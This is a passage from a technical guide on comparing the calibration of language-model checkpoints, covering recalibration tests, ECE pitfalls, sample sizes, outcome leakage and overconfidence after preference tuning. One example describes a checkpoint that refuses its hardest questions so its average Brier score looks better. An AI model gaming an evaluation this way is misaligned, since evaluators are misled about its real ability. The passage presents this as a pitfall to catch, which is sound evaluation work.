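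Models asked about their own answers tend to err the other way, toward overconfidence. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested eleven open models of up to 14 billion parameters on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and questions built around common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both sets, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. Moving stated confidence toward the middle would improve most of these models but harm the forecasters that Alur and colleagues studied.

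### The recalibration test

A hedge changes the labels on a model's groups of questions and leaves the groups alone. The way to detect one is to give both checkpoints the best labels available and see whether any difference remains:

1. Ask both checkpoints the same resolved questions with the same prompt, and record the probabilities.
2. Split the questions at random into a fitting set and a test set.
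3. For each checkpoint separately, find the map g from stated probabilities to new ones that gives the best Brier score on the fitting set.
4. Apply each map, unchanged, to that checkpoint's probabilities on the test set, and compute the Brier score before and after.
5. Compare the two recalibrated scores.

The drop in step 4 estimates a checkpoint's calibration error, as in Siegert's score differences, and the remaining score estimates its refinement. Berta and colleagues prove that, for any proper score, refinement is the lowest score any map g can reach. If a later checkpoint only relabels the earlier one's groups, both have the same minimum. If it also merges some groups, the minimum can rise but not fall, so a pure hedge never improves the recalibrated score.

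With enough questions to fit the maps accurately, the four invented checkpoints come out like this:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.9 → 0.5, 0.1 → 0.167 | no change | no change | 0.9 → 0.563, 0.1 → 0.125 |
| Brier score before | 0.250 | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Brier score after | 0.183 | 0.183 | 0.210 | 0.164 |

B's advantage over A disappears, so a two-line lookup table could have produced the same improvement as B's training. C's apparent gain of 0.040 over A becomes a loss of 0.027. D keeps a gain of 0.019, the part of its improvement that no relabelling of A could reproduce.

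The split in step 2 prevents a map from being tested on the outcomes it was fitted to. Forecasts of the same event made on different dates should all go on the same side of the split. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits each forecast's map on all the other records, and warns that its results may be optimistic because those records include other forecasts of the same event. When questions are scarce, an evaluator can fit a map on each half in turn, test it on the other half, and average the two results.

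Berta and colleagues ran a version of the test on real checkpoints from a small image classifier. Calibration and refinement were best at different points in training, and the checkpoint with the lowest raw loss was best on neither. Over repeated runs on three image data sets, they got a lower final loss by choosing the checkpoint with the best recalibrated score and then correcting its probabilities. They cite Ranjan and colleagues, who found a similar benefit when fine-tuning language models to follow instructions.

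### Choosing the map

No finite set of questions allows a search over all possible maps, so evaluators pick a family. Platt scaling uses a slope a and an intercept b:

g(p) = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Here logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) is the log-odds, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite, so an evaluator first has to move such reports slightly inward, say to 0.01 and 0.99. Temperature scaling sets b to zero and writes the slope as 1/T. Isotonic regression, from the previous section, fits any non-decreasing step function.

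Temperature scaling has no intercept (b = 0), so a report of 0.5 stays at 0.5 and no other report can cross it. The best temperature for checkpoint A is 2.6, which turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.7 and 0.3 and gives a Brier score of 0.210. B's score stays at 0.183, C's stays at 0.210, and D's reaches 0.188. An evaluator who used temperature scaling would wrongly conclude that A's reports carry no more information than C's and that B's carry more than D's. Platt scaling recalibrates A exactly, with a slope of 0.37 and an intercept of −0.80.

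Shen proves that if every stated confidence is above one half and accuracy is below it, temperature scaling must leave an ECE of more than 0.5 minus the accuracy. This floor limited eight of the 22 combinations of model and question set. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, which had an accuracy of 25.5% on the science questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) fitted four kinds of map on half of each data set and tested them on the other half. For Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, isotonic regression to 0.075 and Platt scaling to 0.008. On the MMLU exam questions, where the raw ECE was only 0.176, temperature scaling did slightly better than Platt scaling (0.021 against 0.026).

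Isotonic regression can fit curves that a two-parameter map cannot, but it needs more data and merges neighbouring values. With 200 fitting questions, Shen found that it reduced an average of 20.2 distinct confidence levels to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one. On a small fitting set, the map itself may therefore erase distinctions that the test is meant to detect. Alur and colleagues got a Brier score of 0.1097 with isotonic regression and 0.1071 with Platt scaling. The choice matters less with larger samples. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression changed the ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03.

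Platt scaling is the sensible default for most comparisons of checkpoints, with isotonic regression as a check when there are a thousand questions or more. If the two methods rank the checkpoints differently, it is worth looking at the fitted curves before drawing a conclusion.

Platt scaling with a positive slope also keeps the order of the forecasts, so it cannot change AUROC. AUROC is therefore useful alongside the test, since computing it doesn't require fitting a map.

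When a question has several answer options, temperature scaling usually uses the probabilities of all the options, not just the reported confidence, so two answers with the same reported confidence can have different confidences afterward. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), one group of decisions had a median confidence of 0.999, and after temperature scaling the central 80% ranged from 0.41 to 0.93. This may be a good correction in practice, but it uses information that the reported confidence didn't contain, and a test of the reported confidence has to use that number alone.

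### From patterns to diagnoses

Comparing four measurements at the earlier and later checkpoints, on the same questions, distinguishes most of the candidate explanations. "Same" means equal within sampling error, and "spread" means the standard deviation of the stated probabilities.

| ECE | AUROC | Recalibrated Brier score | Spread of reports | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Same | Same | Narrower | Justified caution (A to B) |
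| Rises | Same | Same | Narrower | Excessive hedging |
| Rises | Same | Same | Wider | New overconfidence |
| Either way | Same | Same | Similar, but the mean moves | Directional tilt |
| Either way | Falls to about 0.5 | Rises to the base-rate score | Near zero | Confidence collapse (A to C) |
| Either way | Rises | Falls | Any | More informative reports (A to D) |

Real training runs often combine a change of scale with a change of information. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, training with the Brier score as the reward cut ECE from 0.110 to 0.057, raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.751, and lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.165. The rise in AUROC suggests some added information, and the fall in ECE suggests a good deal of relabelling.

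Shifting all the forecasts in a bin by that bin's calibration gap lowers the Brier score by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the ECE. The untrained model's squared ECE is 0.012, so relabelling its forecasts in this way on these questions would have lowered its score by at least that much, to 0.174 or less. That reduction is more than half of the gain from training. The trained model would also improve with relabelling, so these figures do not show how much of its lead would remain in the full test.

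AUROC and the recalibrated Brier score can also rank two checkpoints differently, because AUROC counts every yes-no pair equally, whereas the Brier score gives some distinctions more weight than others. The later checkpoint may be better at picking out near-certain cases but worse at ordering doubtful ones, in which case neither checkpoint is more informative in every respect.

### Calibration without knowledge

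The table does not use ECE to judge whether a model has learned anything, and a theorem supports that choice. Imagine a weather forecaster facing an opponent who controls the weather and knows the forecaster's procedure. The opponent makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and keeps it dry otherwise, so no deterministic procedure can be calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who may randomize can bring the forecast probabilities and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close, whatever sequence the opponent picks.

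A simple method of this kind allows only the forecasts 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and keeps a record of how often it rained after each. It can't rain less often than forecast after a 0, or more often than forecast after a 1, so there must be two neighbouring values where it has rained at least as often as forecast after the lower one and at most as often as forecast after the upper one. The forecaster picks between these two at random. Rain worsens the record of the lower value and improves that of the upper one, and a dry day does the reverse, so with the right odds the expected effects nearly cancel. The forecaster needs only this record and no knowledge of meteorology.

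A saved checkpoint can't do this by itself because it receives no outcomes between questions, but a fitting set or training on resolved questions can supply them.

Foster and Hart argue that a forecaster's expertise lies in how it sorts the days. Suppose it rains every other day, and a forecaster gives 75% on the wet days and 25% on the dry ones. This forecaster is miscalibrated, with a Brier score of 0.0625, but it sorts the days perfectly, so changing 75% to 100% and 25% to 0% would remove all the error. Foster and Hart's "calibeating" method makes such corrections as the days go by, replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. In the long run this lowers the Brier score by the full calibration error, even if an opponent chooses the weather.

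Calibeating adapts the recalibration test to questions that resolve one after another. It replaces each stated probability with the average outcome of already resolved questions that were given the same probability, so it needs no separate fitting set. The stated probabilities must repeat often enough for these averages to be reliable.

The weakness of calibration as evidence has had practical consequences. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, a paper presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, took an image classifier with an accuracy of 85% and replaced all its confidences with one number, its accuracy on 10,000 separate images. They then compared this trivial method with standard ones on 40,000 test images:

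| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score (all classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| One constant confidence | 85.14% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The constant would look like the state of the art in a paper that reported only accuracy and ECE. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that reported little else, though they accept that later work has confirmed many of those papers' findings. The problem is visible in the Brier score, which somewhat overstates the damage because Chidambaram and Ge's method also spreads the leftover probability evenly over the other 999 classes.

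Shen's results show the same pattern in language models. Platt scaling cut the smallest Qwen2.5 model's ECE on the science questions from 0.497 to 0.022. But its AUROC was 0.522, so its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The map was fitted to 200 questions and mostly captured the model's accuracy, which was about one third.

### Where the test can mislead

A map uses only the model's reported number. Checkpoint C reports 0.3 for everything, so no map can recover the two groups that checkpoint A separated, although other measures of confidence, such as token probabilities, may still distinguish them.

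A model's recalibrated score can also improve because its answers become less erratic. Alur and colleagues' score improved from 0.1182 with a single forecast per question to 0.1140 with the average of ten, using the same model and no further training. A later checkpoint that varies less from one sample to the next will therefore pass the test even if it has no new information about the world. The bias–information–noise model is meant to separate the effect of less noise from that of more information. Averaging several samples from each checkpoint before fitting the maps removes much of the difference in noise between checkpoints.

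A good average can also hide large errors in subgroups, which is the grouping loss from the previous section. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer risk of 0.6 assigned to two subgroups, one in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do.

Nobody can observe the true risks, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They take cases with similar confidence and use half of them to find a split in the network's internal activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. On the other half, they measure how much the frequency of right answers differs between the two sides, and subtract the difference expected from chance. For a language model that sorted questions by topic, they found no grouping loss on familiar topics, but they did find it on topics missing from the fine-tuning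 data, and isotonic recalibration did not remove it.

*Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that, in one case, standard recalibration improved a language model's Brier score while the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.95 to 1.14. Fitting a separate isotonic map for each subgroup reduced both. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* similarly adds a separate offset to the Platt map for each source of questions, because its model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic data.

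Subgroup maps are good practice when the goal is accurate probabilities, but they complicate comparisons between checkpoints because the evaluator supplies the subgroup labels, so some of the information in the recalibrated forecasts no longer comes from the model. The recalibrated scores should therefore be compared within each subgroup. This also shows when a checkpoint has improved on politics and declined on sport by the same amount, a change that would not appear in the overall score.

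Results from one set of questions may not hold on another. When Alur and colleagues fitted the maps on a different forecasting benchmark, Platt scaling lost about half of its benefit (0.1104, compared with 0.1071 when fitted on the same benchmark and 0.1140 with no correction), and isotonic regression lost nearly all of its own (0.1134). The quality of the ranking can also change. In Shen's study, the largest Gemma 3 model had an AUROC of 0.509 on the science questions and 0.640 on the misconceptions.

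Shen also used the science questions to choose a confidence threshold for each of five models, aiming for an error rate of at most 20% among the answers above the threshold, and then applied the same thresholds to the misconceptions. All five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Fitting a new temperature for each question set reduced the excess for the largest Gemma 3 model from 12.6 points to 0.9, but the excess stayed at about 30 points for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, whose AUROC on the misconceptions was only 0.519.

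## What else can move a score between checkpoints

The recalibration test works only if both checkpoints are scored on the same outcomes and the gap between their scores is larger than chance would produce. Both conditions often fail, and you can't tell from the scores alone.

### Moving difficulty

When a probability refers to the model's own answer, training changes the outcomes as well as the forecasts. The simplest case is a model that always states a confidence of 100%. Each right answer scores 0 and each wrong answer scores 1, so its Brier score is one minus its accuracy. Suppose accuracy rises from 60% to 80%:

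| | Accuracy 60% | Accuracy 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Recalibrated Brier score | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Score for always stating the base rate | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The Brier score and ECE have halved, although the model still writes the same confidence for every answer. Even the recalibrated score has improved, because higher accuracy lowered the uncertainty term. The recalibrated score therefore has to be compared with the base-rate score at the same checkpoint, and here the two are equal at both checkpoints. Below 50% accuracy, higher accuracy raises the uncertainty term instead. A rise from 20% to 50% takes it from 0.16 to 0.25, so a model can learn a great deal and still get a worse Brier score.

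Real models come fairly close to this case. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

AUROC can also fall when a model improves. For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly, all with a confidence of 0.9, and give 25 of its wrong answers a confidence of 0.1 and the other 25 a confidence of 0.9. Training then teaches it the correct answers to the 25 questions where its confidence was low, and it now gives those answers 0.9 as well. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, the Brier score stays at 0.21, and AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.50. The model still gets every question right that it did before, but AUROC falls because all the remaining wrong answers have the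 same confidence as the correct ones.

One control is to give both checkpoints the same questions and proposed answers and have them state the probability that each answer is correct. The outcomes then no longer depend on the checkpoint. This measures how well a model judges answers in general, which may differ from how well it judges its own.

In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) use a different control, the *contrast set* of questions that one checkpoint gets right and the other gets wrong. They compared pre-training checkpoints of three open models (Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Marin 8B) on trivia questions. They measured confidence as the total probability of the model's leading answer, pooled over different wordings. On all the TriviaQA questions, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.90, which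 looks like good self-knowledge.

They then tried a baseline that attached an earlier checkpoint's confidences to the later checkpoints' answers, so the confidences contained no information about the later checkpoints. Its AUROC was still 0.83 to 0.85, because the same questions tend to stay easy or hard throughout training. On the contrast sets, where each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, the baseline scored exactly 0.50 because it gave both answers the same confidence. The models' real confidences scored 0.73 to 0.82.

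That figure is high partly because later checkpoints are usually right more often. A rule based only on which checkpoint came later reached 0.63 to 0.78. When questions learned and questions forgotten get equal weight, Wang and colleagues' results imply that confidence was higher on the right answer in roughly 63% to 68% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. So confidence follows changes in knowledge, but much less closely than the AUROC on all questions suggests.

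Accuracy in a contrast set is always 50%, which makes calibrated confidences look miscalibrated there. Wang and colleagues rescale the two checkpoints' confidences, p₁ and p₂, to p₁(1 − p₂) and p₂(1 − p₁), each divided by the sum of the two. For example, confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 become 0.86 and 0.14. The rescaled values are correct if the original confidences were calibrated and the two outcomes are independent given those confidences.

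### Bias from small samples

A perfectly calibrated model will not look perfectly calibrated on a finite set of questions. In a bin of nₖ questions with true frequency cₖ, the observed frequency varies around cₖ with variance cₖ(1 − cₖ)/nₖ. The reliability term squares that error and weights it by nₖ/N, so nₖ cancels and the expected inflation is

(1/N) Σₖ cₖ(1 − cₖ)

For a calibrated model with forecasts at the midpoints of ten equal bins, the sum of p(1 − p) over the bins is 1.675. Dividing by 200 questions gives an expected reliability term of about 0.008, when it should be zero. Chance inflates ECE more because ECE doesn't square the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies. With 20 questions in each bin, the same model would have an ECE of about 0.07.

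Resolution is inflated by the same sum minus ȳ(1 − ȳ)/N, since chance differences between bins look like real ones. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the usual estimates overstate reliability, understate uncertainty and can err in either direction on resolution. No decomposition is free of bias, but theirs has less. It subtracts

(1/N) Σₖ oₖ(nₖ − oₖ) / (nₖ(nₖ − 1))

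from both reliability and resolution, leaving out bins with a single question, and then adds ȳ(1 − ȳ)/(N − 1) to both resolution and uncertainty. The corrections cancel in the total, so the Brier score doesn't change.

Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, tested the correction on simulated forecasts with a true reliability of 0.034 and a true resolution of 0.029. Over 100 runs of 250 forecasts, the usual estimates of both terms were too high by 0.003 on average, and the correction reduced the average errors to about −0.001 and −0.0003. It did not reduce the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.012 for reliability and 0.008 for resolution, several times the bias.

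The bias matters most when one of the checkpoints being compared uses fewer distinct values than the other. If the later checkpoint has collapsed to a single forecast of 0.3, the bias inflates its reliability term by only 0.001 with 200 questions. The bias alone then makes its reliability look 0.007 better than that of an earlier checkpoint that spreads its forecasts over ten bins.

### Bins and their alternatives

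The choice of bins can also change ECE drastically. Suppose a model gives half the questions a probability of 0.49 and they all resolve no, and gives the other half 0.51 and they all resolve yes. With ten equal bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the two groups and ECE is 0.49. With eleven, both groups fall in the middle bin and ECE is zero. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) simulated a similar case with 1 to 100 bins, and ECE jumped between about 0 and about 0.5 depending on whether the number of bins was odd or even. A version of ECE that adds random noise to the log-odds before measuring stayed steady.

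Part of the trouble is that nearly identical forecasts can have very different values of ECE, even with unlimited data. Moving every forecast in the example by 0.01, to 0.5, would make them perfectly calibrated. ECE is also hard to estimate. If every forecast is a different number, each occurs only once, so nobody can observe how often events given that forecast happen. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem to this effect for the squared version of ECE. If a model's forecasts cover an interval around 0.5, every estimator is off by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution of outcomes, no matter how many questions there are.

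Their alternative, rankECE, sorts the forecasts from low to high and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

rankECE = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(yᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ₊₁)

Neighbours have nearly the same forecast but separate outcomes. If the forecasts are calibrated, the products average to zero. If outcomes are consistently above or below the forecasts, the products are positive on average. The measure needs no bins, and on average it never exceeds the true squared error. It can fall well below that error only if the calibration gap fluctuates sharply as the forecast rises.

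This suits token probabilities, which rarely repeat. For stated confidences, which repeat constantly, Ferro and Fricker's correction has much the same effect, since it amounts to multiplying the errors of questions with identical forecasts. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces bins with a recalibration function fitted on separate questions. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) lets the data set the number of bins, using as many as it can while the observed frequencies keep rising from one bin to the next. Any of these methods is better than ten fixed bins, provided that both checkpoints get the same treatment.

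### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models question by question. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting one score from the other on each question removes that shared variation. In Miller's example, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third. The correlation between two checkpoints of one model will often be higher than 0.5.

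The paired bootstrap applies this idea to any metric. It draws questions at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original, recomputes the metric for both checkpoints on those questions, and records the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* did this with its 965 questions, keeping all five sampled forecasts of each question together. Training on the Brier score changed the Brier score by −0.0213, with an interval from −0.0314 to −0.0118.

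That interval also helps with planning. Its width implies a standard error of 0.005, and multiplying by √965 gives a standard deviation of about 0.155 for the paired differences. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.155² / δ²

Reliably detecting a Brier difference of 0.01 takes about 1,900 questions. A difference of 0.02 takes about 470, and one of 0.005 takes about 7,500. With only 200 questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 0.03, which is larger than the whole effect of training in that experiment. Checkpoints closer together in training will probably have a smaller standard deviation, so it is worth estimating the standard deviation from a pilot run.

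Sampling several answers per question helps too. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference in accuracy from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. But answers to the same question are not independent, so counting them as separate questions overstates the precision of the result. According to *evalci* (2026), sampling randomness alone can make two runs of one model score further apart than the published scores of rival models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small, and therefore includes a null test. The test runs the entire comparison on two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero.

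None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. In the main experiment of *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the model trained on the Brier score narrowly beat the one trained on the logarithmic score (0.1648 against 0.1653). When the team repeated both runs with three random seeds, the model trained on the logarithmic score had the better average (0.1651 against 0.1662). Even when a bootstrap shows that one saved checkpoint is better than another, crediting the training method requires repeated runs.

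### Outcomes that depend on one another

The sample-size formula treats questions as independent, but forecasting questions often aren't. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 100 questions, each asking whether a different cardinal will become pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, but the second has the better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099). All 100 questions depend on a single event, and if an outsider had won, the second forecaster would have had the worse Brier score.

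Elections have the same effect on a larger scale. In September 2024, a forecaster could have assumed that one party would win the US presidency and adjusted every forecast for 2025 to match. This would have produced an excellent score half the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that when many models compete, the top one is likely to have made a bet like this and been lucky. The same applies when a team evaluates thirty checkpoints on one set of questions and keeps the best.

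The remedy is to resample whole groups of related questions in the bootstrap. Miller found that this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The number of questions needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation of the paired differences within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the 1,900 questions become about 5,300. Grouping can't account for an event that affects nearly every question, such as a pandemic, so Paleka and colleagues also advise testing over several separate periods, with a different forecast date for each.

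### Leakage and selection

A later checkpoint has usually been trained on more text, some of which may describe the outcomes, and even a small leak can distort the score. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) models a leak as pulling the forecast toward the outcome from where it would have been without the leak. If the Pull covers a fraction w of that distance, the error is multiplied by (1 − w) and the Brier score by (1 − w)². A forecast pulled halfway therefore gets 75% of the improvement that knowing the outcome would give.

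They confirmed the effect by planting a leak. They trained two copies of an open Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, except that the news-style documents about forecasting questions included the outcomes for one copy and had them removed for the other. A single document per question improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 documents improved it by 0.063. Because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", the copy trained on them also leaned toward "no" on other questions.

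The usual check for leaked outcomes compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied it to five leading models using only questions that resolved after the cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have leaked, yet four of the five failed. Models know more about the months near their cutoff, and this legitimate advantage fades with time just as an advantage from a leak would. Zhang and Stadie prove that separating the two requires more than forecasts and outcomes. One solution is to compare against a control model that had no access to the outcomes, if its knowledge ages at the same rate. For two checkpoints of one model, it is simpler to use questions that resolved after the later checkpoint's training data ended.

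Stated training cutoffs need a margin because a model may know about later events. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its knowledge ran to November, and it then gave the date of a summit held on November 15. They acknowledge that it may have guessed. A model's release date is a safer limit because the model can't have been trained on anything later.

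Search tools can also leak later information, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues limited a web search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October 2024. Giving both checkpoints the same articles doesn't cancel the leak, because a checkpoint that has improved at reading will get more out of them.

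The choice of questions can reveal their answers. "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can be in a set of questions resolved by January 2024 only if the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a similar bias, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers exceeded 80% accuracy. If a team builds its training and test questions by the same method, the model may learn these shortcuts, which would raise its AUROC even if it has learned nothing about the world. It is safest to keep only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the evaluation date.

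Wrong labels favour hedging. Paleka and colleagues cite error rates of 1% to 5% for automatically resolved questions. If 5% of labels are flipped at random, an event with a true probability of 0.99 is labelled "yes" only 94% of the time, so a forecast of 0.94 gets the best expected score under a proper scoring rule. A later checkpoint can therefore score better just because it has stopped giving forecasts near 0 or 1.

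### Prompts, temperature and missing answers

The wording of the request, including the scale, should stay exactly the same across checkpoints. Dai and Wang found that all the models they tested separated right from wrong answers better on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. On a scale of 60 to 100, the models' replies still clustered near the top. If an evaluator switches from 0–100 to 60–100 and converts each scale to run from 0 to 1, a habitual reply of 90 will drop from 0.9 to 0.75, and the model will seem to have become more cautious.

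Sampling temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into each token, should also stay the same between checkpoints. Miller warns against lowering it to reduce noise, because this can shift the average score and make scores vary more between questions. Lowering it distorts sampling agreement even more, because at a temperature of zero nearly every sample is the same and any model will appear to have mode-collapsed.

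Scores also depend on how samples are combined. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, the gain from training with the Brier reward was 0.0213 when the team scored all five forecasts separately and 0.0178 when it scored their median, because taking the median helped the untrained model more than the trained one.

Missing answers are easy to overlook. Suppose a checkpoint has a mean Brier score of 0.16 on 1,000 questions. Its successor refuses the 100 hardest, where the mean was 0.25, and makes identical forecasts on the rest. Dropping the refusals gives the successor a score of 0.15. Replies that the grading software can't parse have the same effect, and they may become more common as answers get longer. In the forecasting experiment, the variant with by far the longest replies also had the most missing forecasts, but only 0.27% were missing, too few to matter much. If 1% were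 missing, the average would differ by 0.01 depending on whether they were scored as 0 or 1, which would be enough to matter.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič et al., 2026) avoids invalid replies by letting the model choose only among valid labels. Where that isn't possible, an evaluator can replace each missing answer with the base rate from separate questions, then repeat the analysis on only the questions that both checkpoints answered. If the two results disagree, the comparison depends on the missing answers.

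### A protocol for comparing two checkpoints

1. Decide what the probability refers to. For events in the world, the outcomes are already fixed. For the model's own answers, prepare a list of proposed answers that both checkpoints will judge.
2. Set the smallest difference worth detecting, estimate the standard deviation from a pilot run, and compute the number of questions, allowing for related outcomes.
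3. Choose questions that resolved after both checkpoints' training data ended and whose answer could have gone either way by the evaluation date. Use a frozen collection of articles in place of live search.
4. Fix the prompt, scale, temperature, number of samples and treatment of missing answers before looking at any results.
5. Run the earlier checkpoint twice and compare it with itself. If the interval excludes zero, look for a fault in the pipeline before going on.
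6. Run both checkpoints, and report accuracy, the base rate, the share of missing answers and the number of distinct probabilities for each.
7. Compute the paired difference in Brier score, with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related questions.
8. Fit a recalibration map for each checkpoint, keeping related questions on the same side of the split. Compare the recalibrated scores and AUROC, again with paired intervals.
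9. Estimate reliability and resolution with the bias correction, using the same bins for both checkpoints.
10. If the probabilities concern the model's own answers, compare each recalibrated score with that checkpoint's base-rate score, and repeat the comparison of confidences on the contrast set.
11. Match the pattern to a diagnosis, then check that it holds on a second period or topic. To credit the training method and not one lucky run, repeat the training with other seeds.

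## Overconfidence after preference tuning

Since 2022, researchers have reported that language models become overconfident during the training that turns them into chat assistants. Most of the evidence is expected calibration error (ECE), which cannot distinguish a change in how the model answers from a loss of information about which answers are right. A few studies also report how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, or give enough data to estimate it, and their results are more mixed.

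### The first reports

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The larger pre-trained models' token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt listed the options with letters. In what they call a quick experiment, they found that the calibration curves of an RLHF-tuned version looked very poor. Temperature scaling with T = 2.5, which lowers a probability of 0.95 to 0.76 when there are two options, largely repaired the curves on three sets of questions. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

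In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the ECE of GPT-4's token probabilities on a subset of the MMLU exam questions rose from 0.007 after pre-training to 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF. The report shows both calibration curves but gives no measure of discrimination.

If tuning spoils the token probabilities, one option is to ask the model for a number. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat. Most of these models didn't expose their token probabilities, so the comparison was between stated confidence and agreement among ten samples. The figures for GPT-4 are typical of the better results:

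| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, sampling agreement | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| ECE, stated confidence | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Brier score after temperature scaling, sampling agreement | 0.077 | 0.186 | 0.362 |
| Brier score after temperature scaling, stated confidence | 0.084 | 0.165 | 0.227 |

Asking for four guesses with a probability for each cut the ECE on TruthfulQA further, to 0.198. On TriviaQA, stated confidence had less than a third of the ECE of sampling agreement, but its Brier score after rescaling was slightly worse, so its advantage there was only in the scale of its confidence values. On the other two sets, it still did better after rescaling. Part of that advantage may arise because sampling agreement gives a confidence of exactly 1 when all ten samples agree, and no temperature can change that value.

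### Token probabilities in newer models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU. Instruction tuning usually combines supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict the text of example answers, with some form of preference tuning. They took confidence from the probabilities of the four option letters. The last column below is the Brier score, computed from the accuracies, of a model that always states its own accuracy:

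| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.171 → 0.201 | 0.234 → 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.123 → 0.143 | 0.192 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.171 → 0.246 | 0.219 → 0.197 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.114 → 0.143 | 0.151 → 0.140 |
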